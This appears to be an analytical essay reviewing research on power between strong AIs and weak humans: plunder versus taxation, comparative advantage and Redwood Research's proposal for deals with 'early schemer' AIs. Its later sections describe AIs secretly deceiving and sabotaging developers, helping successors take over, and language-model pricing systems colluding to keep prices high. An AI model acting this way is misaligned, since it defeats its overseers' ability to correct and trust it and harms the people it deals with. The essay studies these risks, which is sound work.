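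Some safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs may be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient AI would plunder people whom a patient one would tax. The warning is reasonable for an AI that is already strong enough to plunder and can't replace people. If it can replace them, a patient AI may be more dangerous than an impatient one.

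The prospect of a machine can harm cooperation before the machine exists. If Bill and Rose know that it will be ready after round 20, that round is the last in which he needs her to farm, and the backward reasoning about the last harvest can start there.

Thompson thinks people will stay useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up least. Even an AI that is better than people at everything has limited computing power, so it may prefer to use that power to design nanomachines and leave the zinc to people.

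Suppose Bill can dig 100 kilos of zinc an hour and Rose can dig 1, but he could earn 500 points an hour doing other work. He gives up 5 points for each kilo he digs, so he would offer Rose up to 5 points for an hour's digging. If she needs 3 points an hour to live, both can gain.

Now suppose Bill can run as many copies of himself as he likes for 50 points an hour each. Zinc then costs him 0.5 points a kilo, so he will pay Rose at most 0.5 points an hour, which is too little for her to live on. **Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange is worthwhile, but it puts no lower limit on the wage.** The guarantee also depends on Bill having to pay for what he wants, and here he can take it.

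A ruler who owned everything would compare Rose's output with her upkeep. If her food and land took 3 points an hour from him and her work brought in 0.5, he would lose 2.5 an hour by keeping her alive. Thompson similarly argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this raised their output over the long run. By the same logic, someone too old or ill to work would get nothing.

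Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People might pay it to do less harm, but an AI that needs nothing has no use for the payment, and one that wants the payment may be able to take it.

These objections show that Thompson's conclusion depends on the models' assumptions about technology, but they don't show that a strong agent would destroy a weak one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would tax people too if that brought in the most resources. The two papers differ mainly over whether a superintelligence could find a better use for what people have.

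### The power to refuse a partner

The weaker side in Thompson's second model is safer because it can go elsewhere. *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Majeski, 2004) examines the case where only stronger agents can do so.

In these simulations, 60 agents occupied random positions on a 20-by-20 grid and played a repeated game with any immediate neighbours. Agents died if they ran out of points and copied themselves if they collected enough. At the start, 50 agents always defected and 10 cooperated. Majeski gave the cooperators one of two kinds of power, either an extra point from every outcome or the ability to stop dealing with a partner who had defected three times in six meetings and had fewer points than they did.

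The table covers cooperators who never retaliate, which makes them the easiest to exploit. It gives the share of runs in which cooperation took over:

| Game | No extra power | Higher payoffs | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Chicken (mutual defection is worst for both) | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (cooperating is best if the other does) | 60% | 60% | 90% |

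The power to refuse helped more than higher payoffs did. Cooperators who could avoid exploiters survived long enough to reproduce, and their offspring sometimes landed next to other cooperators. The defectors were then left to play mostly each other, and died out. Majeski points out that the cooperators didn't need to punish anyone or warn each other.

Each figure in the first column comes from only five runs, and each of the others from ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation later collapsed at least once in five of the seven successful runs with the power to refuse.

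Majeski gave extra power only to agents who already cooperated, so the simulations show that power can protect cooperators, but not that it makes anyone cooperate. The powerful agents could also use their power only to walk away. Bill, however, can take Rose's harvest without her consent, so his freedom to walk away is of little use to her.

### Misjudging how the weak will respond

A strong agent may also plunder by mistake. Suppose an AI learns from past records that Rose's farm yields 10 points a round, and calculates that ten rounds of plunder will bring it 100. It gets 10 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 28, whereas taxing would have brought it 60.

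*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods of building AI encourage this kind of mistake. Developers usually train and test a system against a fixed world, in which other agents are patterns to predict. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response. The more aggressively the system exploits a pattern, the more reason they have to break it. The paper calls this "self-undermining".

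In one of their imagined examples, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and the apparent demand pushes up prices. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has done what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could also predict the responses. A powerful new system creates situations that no past data describe, people may react to the predictions themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. They add that people may resist or abandon an arrangement they consider illegitimate, even if the AI predicted everything correctly.

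These are good reasons to expect serious mistakes in complicated settings such as markets. They are weaker in the farming example, where Bill only has to realise that Rose won't grow grain for him to steal. And if he has no use for her grain, he loses nothing when she refuses to grow it.

Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition between AIs will produce cooperation by itself. Competition favours cooperators when agents meet repeatedly, can recognise each other, and can build reputations and punish cheats. But AI systems often deal through intermediaries and can be retrained by their developers. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing systems based on language models learned to keep prices above the competitive level. This is a problem for Thompson's second model, because people gain little by fleeing to a rival AI if the AIs have all learned to take the same large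 share.

### Deals with AI systems that expect replacement

For now, people are the stronger side in their dealings with AI. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose using this advantage. An early schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers, has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and expects a more capable model to replace it soon.

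Such an AI could try to help its successor take over. But the successor may have different goals, and the two can't agree on a reward because the successor doesn't exist yet. People can offer the AI a deal now. The AI would show how it had deceived its developers, stop sabotaging their work and report any security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests.

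Suppose the AI values each extra share of the world's future resources equally and has a 1% chance of getting all of them. An offer of 5% from people is better than its own prospects if it thinks they are more than 20% likely to keep their word. An AI with a 60% chance of taking over would want more than 60%, even from people it trusted completely. Redwood Research therefore concentrates on AIs that are still weak.

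An early schemer delivers its side of the bargain first, while people still hold the payment. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* rejects a different bargain, in which people would deliver first and the AI would then become too strong for them to make it keep its word.

The AI now has to trust people, which is difficult. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue. By default it will forget the negotiation, while the company will remember everything the AI revealed. Once replaced, it will be unable to punish anyone, like the creatures in Hume's example. Redwood Research considers credible commitment the main obstacle. The foundation is one response, since the AI would have to trust the trustees rather than the company that is about to retire it. People also have some reason to pay if later AIs will learn whether they kept their earlier promises.

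Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow until better tools can show whether the AI kept its side of the deal. An AI that wants only immediate rewards could not accept this, but one that cares about a lasting cause, such as animal welfare, could accept it even though it would no longer be running when the foundation spent the money.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on the website LessWrong, treats the value of a deal as roughly the product of what the AI gains, what people gain, and how far each side can trust the other. If any of these is zero, there is no deal. An AI company may lack the authority to promise a share of the future. AI might also improve so fast that systems go almost directly from being weak enough for developers to control without a deal to being too strong to accept one.

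The post recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon. A promise never to attempt a takeover is hard to check, but evidence of past deception can be easy to check. If the AI provides that evidence and receives payment before the company replaces it, neither side has to trust the other for long.
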